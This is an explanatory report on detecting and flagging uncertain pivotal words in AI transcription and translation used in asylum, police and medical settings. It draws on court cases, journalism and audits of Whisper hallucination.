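# Flagging uncertainty on pivotal words in AI translation and transcription for high-stakes settings

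## How machines choose words, and which words decide outcomes

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Machine translation (MT) software, now often a large language model, turns text or speech in one language into another. Public services use these tools, often where no interpreter is available. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom. A third had used MT at work, mostly in health and social care but also in legal, emergency and police services. Few had any training in it, and many relied on free public tools on their own phones and computers.

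AI translation and transcription systems now get most words right, but they can still make a mistake on the one word that decides an asylum claim, a police search or a drug dose. Researchers working on uncertainty flagging study whether software can detect that such a word is in doubt, and how it should alert the person relying on the text.

In an invented asylum interview, an official asks the applicant, who answers in English, what the soldiers did when they came to her family's house. She says, "They did not take my brother," but she turns her head as she speaks, and the microphone barely picks up the "not". A speech recogniser produces the written record. If it misses that word, the record will read "They did take my brother", which contradicts her earlier statement that he escaped the raid. A second official, who was not in the room and has only the text, decides the claim and may conclude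 that she is lying.

### One token at a time

A recogniser first turns the sound into numbers. Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, measures the recording in overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds. A second component, the decoder, then writes the text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step, as *Muting Whisper* (2024) sets out, the decoder computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the audio and the tokens already on the page. Usually it takes the likeliest one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

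P(text | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | token 1, audio) × … × P(token N | all earlier tokens, audio)

*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to describe recognisers built around a large language model, which it calls the dominant design today. Translation works the same way, with the source sentence in place of the audio. Whisper uses one decoder for both jobs. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it to transcribe or translate depending on a single token placed before the text (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*).

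Suppose the recogniser in the asylum interview has written "They did". For the next token, it assigns a probability of 0.55 to "take", 0.43 to "not" and 0.02 to everything else, so it writes "take". It then adds "my" and "brother", each with a probability of 0.99. The result, "They did take my brother", is slightly emphatic but good English, and a reader cannot tell from the text that the choice between "take" and "not" was close.

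The probabilities add up to one however poor the audio is, so some token always ranks highest. The decoder uses the audio, the text so far, and what the model learned in training about which words tend to follow which. Radford and colleagues fed Whisper the preceding transcript in the hope that context would settle unclear sounds, and it often does. They also found that early versions of Whisper wrote plausible names for the people speaking, and that these were almost always wrong. Many training transcripts included speakers' names, so the model produced names too, even though thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal who is talking.

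Newer designs have the same weakness. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in difficult conditions the language model's predictions can override the acoustic evidence. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example from noisy audio, where a speech model identified the type of request correctly but replaced "rap" with "rock", a word of the same kind. The extreme case is hallucination, which is fluent output with no basis in the audio. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 86.88% for Whisper large-v3 on recordings that contained no speech.

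Weak evidence sometimes produces errors that a reader spots at once. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that when 30% of the audio was masked, the smallest Whisper model tested inserted more than 51,000 words, and 86% of those insertions were phrases repeating in a loop. A single doubtful word in an otherwise well-supported sentence is more dangerous because it is harder to notice.

The direction of the error is also unpredictable. In English, "did" comes before "not" far more often than before "take", so the system is biased towards "not" in the applicant's sentence. The same bias could insert a "not" into the testimony of someone who said "They did take my brother" while a door slammed.

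Fluency also affects how much readers trust a translation. Carpuat and colleagues reviewed studies of people who use machine translation but aren't translators. They found that clumsy wording tends to lower trust more than wrong meaning does, although wrong meaning is what misleads people who act on the text.

### What the word error rate counts

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). It compares the output with a correct transcript, the reference, and counts the words that the system substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

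WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) counts every error equally. Suppose a speaker says "The wound is clean and dry", which is six words. If the recogniser writes "A wound is clean and dry", it has made one substitution, and the WER is 1/6, or about 17%. If it writes "The wound isn't clean and dry", the WER is the same. Many evaluations standardise both texts before counting errors. The procedure that Radford and colleagues used removes "uh" and "um" and expands contractions, so "isn't" becomes "is not" and the substitution becomes an insertion, which still counts as one error. In an interview of 5,000 words, a lost "not" raises the WER by 0.02 of a percentage point.

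Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, measured the mismatch between word error rate (WER) and changes in meaning. They deleted one "not" from each of four 19-word passages about flights and meetings. In one passage, the deletion reversed the traveller's reason for choosing a flight but didn't change the booking. In another, it reversed whether a colleague would come to the meeting. The WER was 0.0526 in all four cases. They then added fillers and repeated words to a question about reserving seats and removed punctuation. These changes raised the WER to 0.3793, about seven times the rate for a deleted "not", without changing the question's meaning.

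Some evaluators now separately measure errors in the words that matter in their setting. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) also calculates WER for sums of money alone, because errors in those words can cost money in a negotiation. *Beyond WER* (2026), a test of software that writes up medical consultations, reports the share of conversations in which any clinically relevant finding is reversed, such as "no fever" becoming "fever".

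### Pivotal words

A word is pivotal if a plausible alternative would lead the reader to a different decision. The alternative must be plausible. Replacing "brother" with "passport" would make the claim look quite different, but nobody could mishear one as the other, so that alternative does not make "brother" pivotal. There must also be a decision to make. If the applicant had said her sentence to a friend on the phone, the faint "not" would matter to the friend, but it would not be pivotal because the friend would have no claim to decide.

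The usual kinds, with invented examples:

| Kind | Source | Output | Decision at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "She is allergic to penicillin" | "She isn't allergic to penicillin" | Whether to prescribe it |
| Number or dose | "fifteen milligrams" | "fifty milligrams" | How much the nurse gives |
| Date | "the thirteenth of June" | "the thirtieth of June" | Whether an appeal met its deadline |
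| Pronoun | "He had the knife" | "She had the knife" | Whom the police arrest |
| Kinship term | "my cousin" | "my brother" | Whether a relative counts as close family |
| Drug name | "hydroxyzine", for itching | "hydralazine", for blood pressure | Which drug the pharmacist hands over |
| "May" or "must" | "You may open the bag" | "You must open the bag" | Whether consent to a search was free |

Two findings count against flagging every word of the kinds in such a table. The first is how often these words occur. In *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of survey interviews that people conducted through virtual-reality avatars, 19.8% of sentences contain a negation. A system that flagged every negation would mark about a fifth of the sentences in a conversation like that, nearly all of them correct.

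A type of word that matters little on average can still decide a particular case. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) examines which corrections to French transcripts do most to restore the meaning. Correcting nouns, proper nouns and verbs helps most, while correcting pronouns and conjunctions makes little difference. That may well be right for French speech in general, but it doesn't help a detective who only needs to know whether the witness said "he" or "she".

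A word's type can suggest that it is pivotal, but the test is whether getting it wrong would change a decision. Lu and colleagues built their measure on a similar idea. They sort errors into those that leave the situation intact, those that change what the listener understands but not the outcome, and those that change the outcome, including what someone decides or does. The same substitution can fall into different groups in different passages. To check that people can apply the scheme, they had two doctoral students label 120 edits independently, and the two agreed on 108. Seven of the 12 disagreements were over whether a change of information also changed the outcome, which is the distinction that makes a word pivotal. The passages were short and covered everyday matters, such as sending a draft to a client. Case files are probably harder to label, because the rater needs to know asylum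 law or pharmacology to say what would follow from an error.

### Three sources of doubt

A word can be in doubt for different reasons, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

The sound itself may be unclear, as with the applicant's "not". Noise, distance or a dropped connection can cause this, and *From No to Know* (2025) notes that accent and pronunciation can obscure negation in particular. The remedy is to ask the speaker to repeat the phrase, move the microphone, or replay the recording.

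The source may also be ambiguous, even when the recording is clear. Spanish lets a speaker leave out the subject pronoun, so "Dijo que no sabía" can mean "She said that I did not know" as well as "He said that he did not know". English needs the pronouns, so a translation system supplies them. If the claim depends on what the applicant knew, the pronoun before "did not know" is pivotal, though she never said it. Replaying the recording won't resolve the ambiguity. Someone has to ask her whom she meant, or the translation has to note that the original leaves it open. Carpuat and colleagues point out that professional translators repair unclear source texts using their knowledge of the subject and the translation's purpose, but they cite an estimate that 99.97% of people who use machine translation are not professional translators.

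Homophones cause a similar problem within one language. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) observe in *Ask, Don't Guess* that repeating the word clearly doesn't correct the error, because the two words sound alike every time.

The last source is gaps in the model's training. The name of a small village or a new medicine may come through clearly but have no good match among the words the model has learned, so the model writes the nearest familiar one. In these cases, the speaker can spell the name, the system can check a list of local names or drugs, or a person who knows the area can review it.

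Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, built a spoken dialogue system around this difference. It separates "perception" errors, where the signal is bad, from "comprehension" errors, where the signal is clean but the content is unfamiliar. It handles perception errors by asking the user to repeat the words or find a quieter room, and comprehension errors by asking the user to clarify or spell. If it detects both on the same word, it treats the error as one of comprehension, because repeating an unfamiliar word would not help. They argue that ordinary confidence scores don't distinguish between the two. Their scheme has no category for an ambiguous source, which is reasonable for a system that only transcribes speech, but a translation system needs one.

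### Three forms of signal

A system that detects uncertainty can report it as a score, a mark on the word or a question to the speaker.

A confidence score is meant to estimate how likely a word is to be correct. The simplest kind uses probabilities the model already computes during decoding. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) describes this method, which takes the probability of each chosen token as that token's confidence and averages these to score the whole word. Averaging can hide a doubtful token. If "hydroxyzine" consists of three tokens at 0.99, 0.45 and 0.98, the word scores 0.81, although the weak token may be the one that separates it from another drug. Calibration is how closely scores match the share of words that are actually correct, and raw scores tend to be too high.

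Deleted words are a worse problem. Jia and Van hamme leave them out of their experiments because a missing word can't be given a score. The applicant's disputed word was deleted, so it has no score. In "They did take my brother", the low score, 0.55, belongs to "take", a word she did say. If "They" scores 0.98 and "did" 0.97, the sentence averages 0.90, and an official who saw only that average would probably read on.

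To mark an uncertain word, the system compares the word's score with a threshold, then underlines the word, brackets it, or prints the rival reading, as in "They did [not?] take my brother". It can also abstain and leave a gap, as in "They did [unclear] take my brother". The bracketed "not" gives the official more information because it shows what is at stake, but it also suggests an answer. To print either version, the system must first detect that a word is missing, which requires evidence besides the scores of the words it wrote.

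The system that Parashar and colleagues built quotes the words on either side of the doubtful stretch and asks the speaker what came between them. In the interview, it would say that it did not catch what came between "did" and "take", and ask the applicant to repeat it. This wording avoids suggesting a "not" that she might simply agree to. The template suits unclear audio because it asks for repetition. An omitted pronoun would need a different question, such as "Who did not know?", and an unfamiliar name would need a request to spell it.

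Asking the speaker to clarify interrupts the conversation and works only while the speaker is present. An official who reads the file months later can at best check the recording, and needs a mark or a score to know which part to play.

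## Reported cases in which one word changed an outcome

Reported cases can show how one word led to an arrest, a search or a refused claim, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts correct translations or unnoticed errors. Court rulings document some of the cases well, while others rest on a single translator's account.

### "Intoxicado"

People made this kind of mistake long before machines did. According to the law firm Nelson Hardiman, an eighteen-year-old baseball player named Willie Ramirez lost consciousness in 1980 and was taken to a South Florida hospital. His family said he was "intoxicado", which in their Spanish meant ill from something he had eaten or drunk. In the usual account, hospital staff took this to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose while he was bleeding inside the skull. He was left permanently disabled. *Intoxicado Case Translation Mishap*,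 a page by the translation company The Language Doctors, puts the legal cost at $71 million.

Details of the case vary between accounts. In Whittaker's *$71 million for one word misinterpreted*, a translators' forum thread, a contributor noted that the speaker is sometimes the patient and sometimes his mother or girlfriend, and that the patient is either 18 or 22. Gail Price-Wise's book about the case, which Paradigm Education recommends, lists prejudice as well as mistranslation in its subtitle. If staff already suspected drugs, the word only confirmed their suspicion.

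Nobody in the room had an obvious reason to doubt the word, since "intoxicado" and "intoxicated" look and sound alike. Asking what he had taken would have cleared up the misunderstanding.

### Consent to a search

American police can search a car without a warrant if the driver freely agrees, so a mistranslated request can affect whether a court admits what they find as evidence. The fullest account of such a case is the 2018 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*. On 21 September 2017, a state trooper stopped Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. The trooper testified that he typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and that Cruz-Zamora agreed. The trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine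 and cocaine.

Google Translate renders the first of those questions as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" Unlike "search", "buscar" normally takes as its object the thing you are looking for, not the place you are looking in, so the question sounds like a request to look for the car. Back-translation (translating the output back into the original language) exposed the problem at the hearing by producing "Can I find the car", and Wolting could have run the same check at the roadside.

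A confidence score might not have helped. "Buscar" is the most common translation of "search", so the software may well have given it a high probability. Cruz-Zamora gave much clearer signs of confusion. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times that he said he didn't understand. Just before the supposed consent, he said something in Spanish about looking for it in front of the car, then asked "¿Cómo?" Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah" and "go".

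Nobody knows what Cruz-Zamora was answering, because the typed questions and their translations were not kept. The judge excluded the drugs as evidence. He also rejected the argument that Wolting had relied on the software in good faith, partly because Wolting admitted he had other options. A log of the questions and translations would have shown what the software wrote, but not what Cruz-Zamora understood.

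A Texas court had reached the opposite result a year earlier on almost the same words. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes how the trooper in *United States v. Salas Antuna* pointed to his eyes while asking to look and search. According to the Kansas order, he asked both in English and with "Puedo buscar", and the driver responded by opening the trunk. This showed that the driver had understood the request, so the imprecise verb no longer mattered.

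In a third case, the software chose a better verb, but the court still rejected the consent. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* (2021) quotes at length from the federal ruling on a stop in Pennsylvania in February 2020. The trooper said into his phone, "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The software translated "search" as "registrar", the ordinary Spanish verb for searching a car or a house, but the government offered the judge no evidence of what it meant. An FBI linguist translated the Spanish back as a statement beginning "I like to search the car". This version lost the "would" and turned the question "okay?" into part of the statement, "that it is all right".

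The judge considered a statement like that much more coercive than a request. The trooper's English was partly to blame, because he left out the subject and relied on "okay?" to make it a question. The better prompt here would have asked him, before translation, whether he meant to request permission. Google Translate "need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent", the judge wrote. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that he still refused to exclude the fentanyl the trooper had found, holding that the police had enough suspicion to search without consent. The mistranslation therefore changed the ruling on consent but did not help the driver.

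The signs that translation was failing were clearest in another Pennsylvania stop, in December 2018. Judge Dubow (2021), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, describes a trooper and a driver passing a phone with a translation app back and forth. If either man paused before finishing a sentence, the app stopped recording and started translating. It left many of the driver's answers untranslated and turned some long ones into nonsense, including "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper kept using the app, although he had a Spanish consent form in his vehicle.

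The trooper then used the app to ask the driver whether he could "see" the luggage. The driver said yes, and later testified that he thought the trooper only wanted to see it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana. One panel of appeal judges found the consent valid in 2020, but a larger panel reheard the case and upheld the exclusion of the evidence. The driver was standing in the cold without a jacket and the trooper still had his papers, which also counted against the police.

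The trooper himself chose the word "see", so a system that flags doubtful translations could have translated it perfectly and flagged nothing. A warning after the nonsense about the bear might have led him to use the printed form, but he had already seen the nonsense and ignored it.

Cruz-Zamora and the two Pennsylvania drivers all had drugs in their cars, which gave them evidence to challenge. When a driver with nothing to hide says yes to a question she has misunderstood, she drives away and no court hears about the translation.

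### A greeting read as a threat

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself beside a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit. His Arabic caption was a morning greeting. Facebook automatically translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

In *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017), a police spokeswoman confirmed that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him soon afterwards. Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account, according to *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017).

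Outsiders could only guess at the cause. Readers commenting on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, identified the word in the screenshot as a colloquial short form of "may God give them a good morning". One suggested that the software had confused it with a verb for "slaughter" that differs by one letter. Another found a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning".

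Colloquial forms are probably scarcer than formal Arabic in the text such software learns from, so it may well have given this translation a low probability. The officers relied on the translation itself, so they would have seen a flag on it. One commenter noted that the screenshot included a link, but only for rating the translation. An Arabic speaker could have explained the phrase in a minute. This is the case in which a flag would most plausibly have prevented the harm, although the photograph also worried the police because attackers had used bulldozers before.

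Immigration officials have used translation software in a similar way. ProPublica reported in 2019 that American officers had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting asylum applicants' social media.

### Statements in American asylum claims

In the best-known asylum case, the word was a pronoun. In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, who works with the coalition Respond Crisis Translation, was helping a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan and had already been refused asylum by a US court. The woman had said in her interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to put other people there with her. Mirkhail reviewed the papers and concluded that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

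Rest of World published Mirkhail's account in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). The article doesn't include the name of the tool or the court, the original Pashto, or any later outcome. Without the original sentence, readers can't tell whether the software mistranslated a clear "I" or had to choose between two possible readings, so they can't know whether its probabilities would have been low.

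The judge noticed the contradiction and counted it against the applicant. Flagging "we" as uncertain would have suggested another explanation, if the flag had stayed in the copy that reached the court. The woman could have cleared this up if someone had asked her in Pashto whether she was alone.

A Brazilian known by the pseudonym Carlos spent six months in immigration detention after fleeing gang activity. Carlos, who speaks Portuguese and can't read, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that he filled in his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. His translator, Samara Zuza, said that the form sent to the court had reversed sentences and the wrong city and state. She thinks his first attempts to get out were rejected because of these errors. Carlos left detention in May 2020, after the two began working together.

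That is her opinion of the cause, and the article doesn't give the court's reasons. It also describes a form full of mistakes, with no single word that decided the outcome. Software can often easily check place names against a list. But Carlos couldn't have read an underlined word or a confidence score in any language, so a warning would have had to be a spoken question in Portuguese.

Context also reported that software had turned names into months of the year. Ariel Koren, who founded Respond Crisis Translation, said the group had "countless examples" of such errors, but the article describes no claim that failed because of one. "Asad" could be mistranslated this way because it is both a man's name and a month in the Afghan calendar. A careful official would probably suspect an error in "August came to the house", but "August was when they came" would look normal.

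The 40% figure that appears in discussions of this subject comes from these reports. Koren told Context that one of her translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Rest of World quotes Muhammed Yaseen, from the same group's Afghan team, as expecting at least 40% of asylum decisions to be wrong if officials relied on machines. Yaseen may be the translator Koren cited. Neither figure measures how often translation errors change outcomes, because Koren's covers problems in cases that had come to a translator for help and Yaseen's is a forecast.

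Repetition makes the evidence look broader than it is. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases*, lists five articles, but all are versions of the September 2023 Context story. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the changed pronoun as "one reported case" and adds no new evidence.

### British asylum cases

In a British asylum appeal decided on 5 October 2026, a witness called YR had written a letter in Arabic stating that the appellant was a "distinguished" member of the Muslim Brotherhood. The English translation ended with an offer to adapt the text, for example into "more neutral wording". The barrister Matthew Lee recounts in *AA v SOSHD* (2026) that the judge noticed this line, which the solicitors who filed the translation had missed, and asked about it. YR had first said that his daughter translated the letter,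 but he then explained that ChatGPT had translated it and she had compared the two versions.

Nobody showed that the translation was wrong. The opposing side didn't ask the judge to give it less weight, but did argue that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his involvement. A word like "distinguished" could create that discrepancy if the original Arabic was weaker. The leftover line showed that a machine had produced the English, but it didn't help the judge find any doubtful words.

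The Home Office, which decides British asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all caseworkers have had it since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Nobody tells claimants when the Home Office has used it on their case. Some authorities also analyse how applicants speak. *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) describes software that compares a person's accent with recorded samples to produce evidence of nationality.

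The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists in the pilot read every summary before caseworkers could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 users who gave usable survey replies, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a line had to search the transcript for its source.

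After the rollout, specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%), according to freedom-of-information replies reported in Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. He estimates that they checked about three in every thousand summaries. The pilot may have used a different standard, so the two failure rates aren't strictly comparable. Under the current rules, a summary fails if it is useless for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Leaving out an important fact lowers a separate relevance score, but a low relevance score alone isn't enough for a summary to fail.

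None of this identifies a claim that was wrongly decided because of a summary, and the pilot showed no effect on decision quality in its small sample. But summarising could undo the benefit of flagging words in the transcript. If the transcript of the invented interview read "They did [unclear] take my brother", a summary might state that soldiers took the brother, without mentioning that a word was unclear.

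Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, said in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. Illingworth points out that the tool's measured saving of 23 minutes per case came from spending less time reviewing the transcript, where any flag would appear. The applicant can correct the record of her interview but never sees the summary.

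## Audits of speech recognition that invents text

Researchers count unreported errors by running recordings with known content through a speech recogniser and checking the output. Most audits of serious errors have looked for hallucination, and most of those have tested Whisper.

### The 2023 audit of Whisper

The best-known audit, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), tested Whisper as it was in spring 2023, so its figures are out of date. It used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection, in which people retell fairy tales, describe pictures and talk about their lives. Some of the speakers have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to produce words, and the rest are a control group without it. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of this speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.

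The researchers sent the segments to Whisper in April and again in May, because invented text tended to change between runs while correct text stayed the same. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began with something close to that, but the first added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl and the second about sticks dipped in egg wash. A program flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more than the person said. The researchers then reviewed these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

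Those segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers classed 38% of them as harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and what the researchers called false authority, such as thanking viewers or sending them to a website, in 8%. One speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". Another described a girl who phoned her father about a cat in a tree, and Whisper added "That's my daughter." The second addition is more dangerous in a case file because it looks like ordinary testimony, while an official would probably question the first.

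Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The researchers suspected that pauses caused the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group. When they accounted for pauses, the number of words and the speakers' backgrounds, the effect of aphasia was no longer significant at the 5% level. This fits their explanation, and they expect the same problem for anyone who hesitates often, including people speaking a second language, as many asylum applicants do.

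The method missed invented text that was the same both times, so 1.4% is probably too low. The comparison with other companies is weaker. Koenecke and colleagues found no similar hallucinations from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they reported this for the 187 segments on which Whisper had failed, and most of the other systems were never tested on the rest, so the comparison could not show whether those systems would invent text on other segments.

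OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December, only 12 (6%) still produced hallucinations. In the spring, about 83% of their transcripts had contained invented text. Some of the improvement was likely chance, since the researchers had chosen these segments for their failures, but chance can't explain a drop that large.

### Three ways an audit can mislead

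Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six services on 6,185 AphasiaBank segments. The audit appeared in June 2026, but its main transcripts date from October 2023, and Google has since replaced the model they tested. The paper is therefore more useful for designing an audit than for choosing a service.

All six services had a higher word error rate (WER) for speakers with aphasia. Rev AI did best, at 12% against 6% for the control group, and Microsoft did worst, at 17% against 9%. When the researchers compared segments matched for background noise, word count, and the speaker's age, gender, race and education, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 percentage points but remained statistically significant for every service.

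Mei and colleagues warn auditors about three choices that can distort such results. One is how auditors clean the text before counting errors. Rev AI's average WER for speakers with aphasia fell from 78% to 20% when the researchers removed "um" and other fillers, and whether Whisper or Amazon scored better depended on how much they removed. The researchers also asked people with aphasia which version they preferred. All six who answered chose the cleanest, without fillers, broken-off words or repetitions. A doctor assessing the patient's speech might want all of these kept, and so might a judge who needs to know whether a witness hesitated.

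Averages for broad groups can also hide large differences. The average word error rate (WER) was 13% for people whose aphasia leaves their speech fluent and 21% for those who struggle to produce words, compared with 7% for the control group. Whisper ranked third of the six services for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe. African American speakers had a WER about 5 percentage points higher than white speakers after adjustment for other factors, but the sample included only 38 African American speakers, four of them in the control group.

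The third warning is against relying on WER alone, because it doesn't separate invented sentences from ordinary mistakes. Mei and colleagues manually identified 56 Whisper transcripts with hallucinations, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. Hallucinations appeared in about 1.2% of segments from these speakers and 0.2% of segments from other speakers, a much wider gap than in the earlier audit. In 35 of the 56 transcripts, Whisper wrote in a language other than English, an error the earlier audit didn't count. Mei and colleagues found no hallucinations from the other five services, but they only spot-checked those.

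### Recordings without speech

The simplest test for hallucination uses recordings without speech, so any text in the output must be invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such clips and got text from 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. The rate also varied with clip length. In a smaller set of sounds cut or extended to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.

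Three studies from 2026 ran similar tests on the same model, Whisper: *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli), *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues), and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala).

| Study | Audio | Clips | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Noise, everyday sounds and silence, no music | 301,317 | 40.3% |
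| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Environmental sounds | 800 | 44.25% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds | 8,732 | 76.08% |
| Borodin and colleagues | Silence, noise and music | 630 | 77.0% |
| Zolkepli | Quiet room | 42 | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Music | 600 | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% |

The rates vary because the sounds, settings and counting rules differ. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left on Whisper's built-in filter, which discards output when the model estimates a high probability that there is no speech. Zolkepli's figure is 100% for all three kinds of audio if a lone full stop counts as output.

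An interviewer should not expect to match any of these rates. Zolkepli also searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for text written over silence and for words repeated in a loop. He found them in 54.7% of clips from a YouTube collection with heavy background noise, but in only 0.41% from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos that its makers had cut down to the speech. Koenecke and colleagues also cut their recordings down to speech, so an office that gives a recogniser a whole interview, including pauses and background noise, may get more invented text than the 1.4% they found.

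Some recognisers invent text far less often than Whisper. Borodin and colleagues tested fifteen on clips without speech, and the share of clips in which a recogniser produced words ranged from 1.9% to 99.7%. Canary-1B, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, did so in 77.5% of clips, about the same as Whisper large-v3. The lowest rate came from a transducer, a design that moves through the audio in small steps and can output a blank at each one. It was also slightly more accurate than Whisper on clean audiobook recordings, so reducing invented text doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. None of the fifteen was built around a large language model.

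Changes that make Whisper invent less text can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version that other developers had adapted for Malay, partly by training it on audio without speech. It wrote words for 9.3% of the "other sounds" clips, but it recovered only 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original. Borodin and colleagues adjusted a small Whisper model to end transcripts more readily. This reduced the share of speechless clips with invented words from 91.7% to 3.3%, but the adjusted model returned nothing for 8% of clean speech clips, 39% of accented ones and 43% of noisy ones.

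Such a fix could make matters worse for the asylum applicant with the faint "not", because it keeps invented words out of the record by deleting more of her real speech. People with accents or poor recordings lose the most. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, whose own method also rejects some real speech, suggest keeping doubtful segments and flagging them for a person to check.

### Invented words in real speech

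*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) examines what recognisers invent while people are talking, which tests on silence can't show. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and marked every word in seven recognisers' transcripts that matched nothing in the audio. Two annotators marked each clip, and a third settled their disagreements.

All seven recognisers invented words. The share of clips affected was 23.8% for Whisper large-v3, and 33.6% and 33.7% for NVIDIA's Canary-1B and Parakeet. These rates are high, and don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. Unlike the 187 AphasiaBank segments, these clips weren't chosen for one company's failures, so the results are good evidence that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI's models.

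Many of the inventions were very short, and "you", "thank you", "okay", "good", "yeah" and "yes" were among the most common. An extra "okay" is usually harmless on an earnings call, but a "yes" invented while a driver was silent during a roadside search would be a pivotal word.

Mei and colleagues found a related error in a February 2024 experiment. When they cut recordings off mid-sentence, Whisper sometimes added a word or two that seemed to continue the sentence. An app that stops listening when the speaker pauses, like the one used in the 2018 Pennsylvania stop, makes the same kind of cut.

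### Whisper in hospitals

In *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, published by the Associated Press in October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported that hospitals were using Whisper despite OpenAI's warning against using it in "high-risk domains". They wrote that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Schellmann is also an author of both AphasiaBank audits, so the report and the audits are not fully independent.

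Nabla's tool deleted the recordings, which the company said was for data safety. A doctor who doubted a line in the transcript could rely on memory or ask the patient again, but could not replay the recording. Doctors would have the same problem with any word the software flagged. Nabla said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

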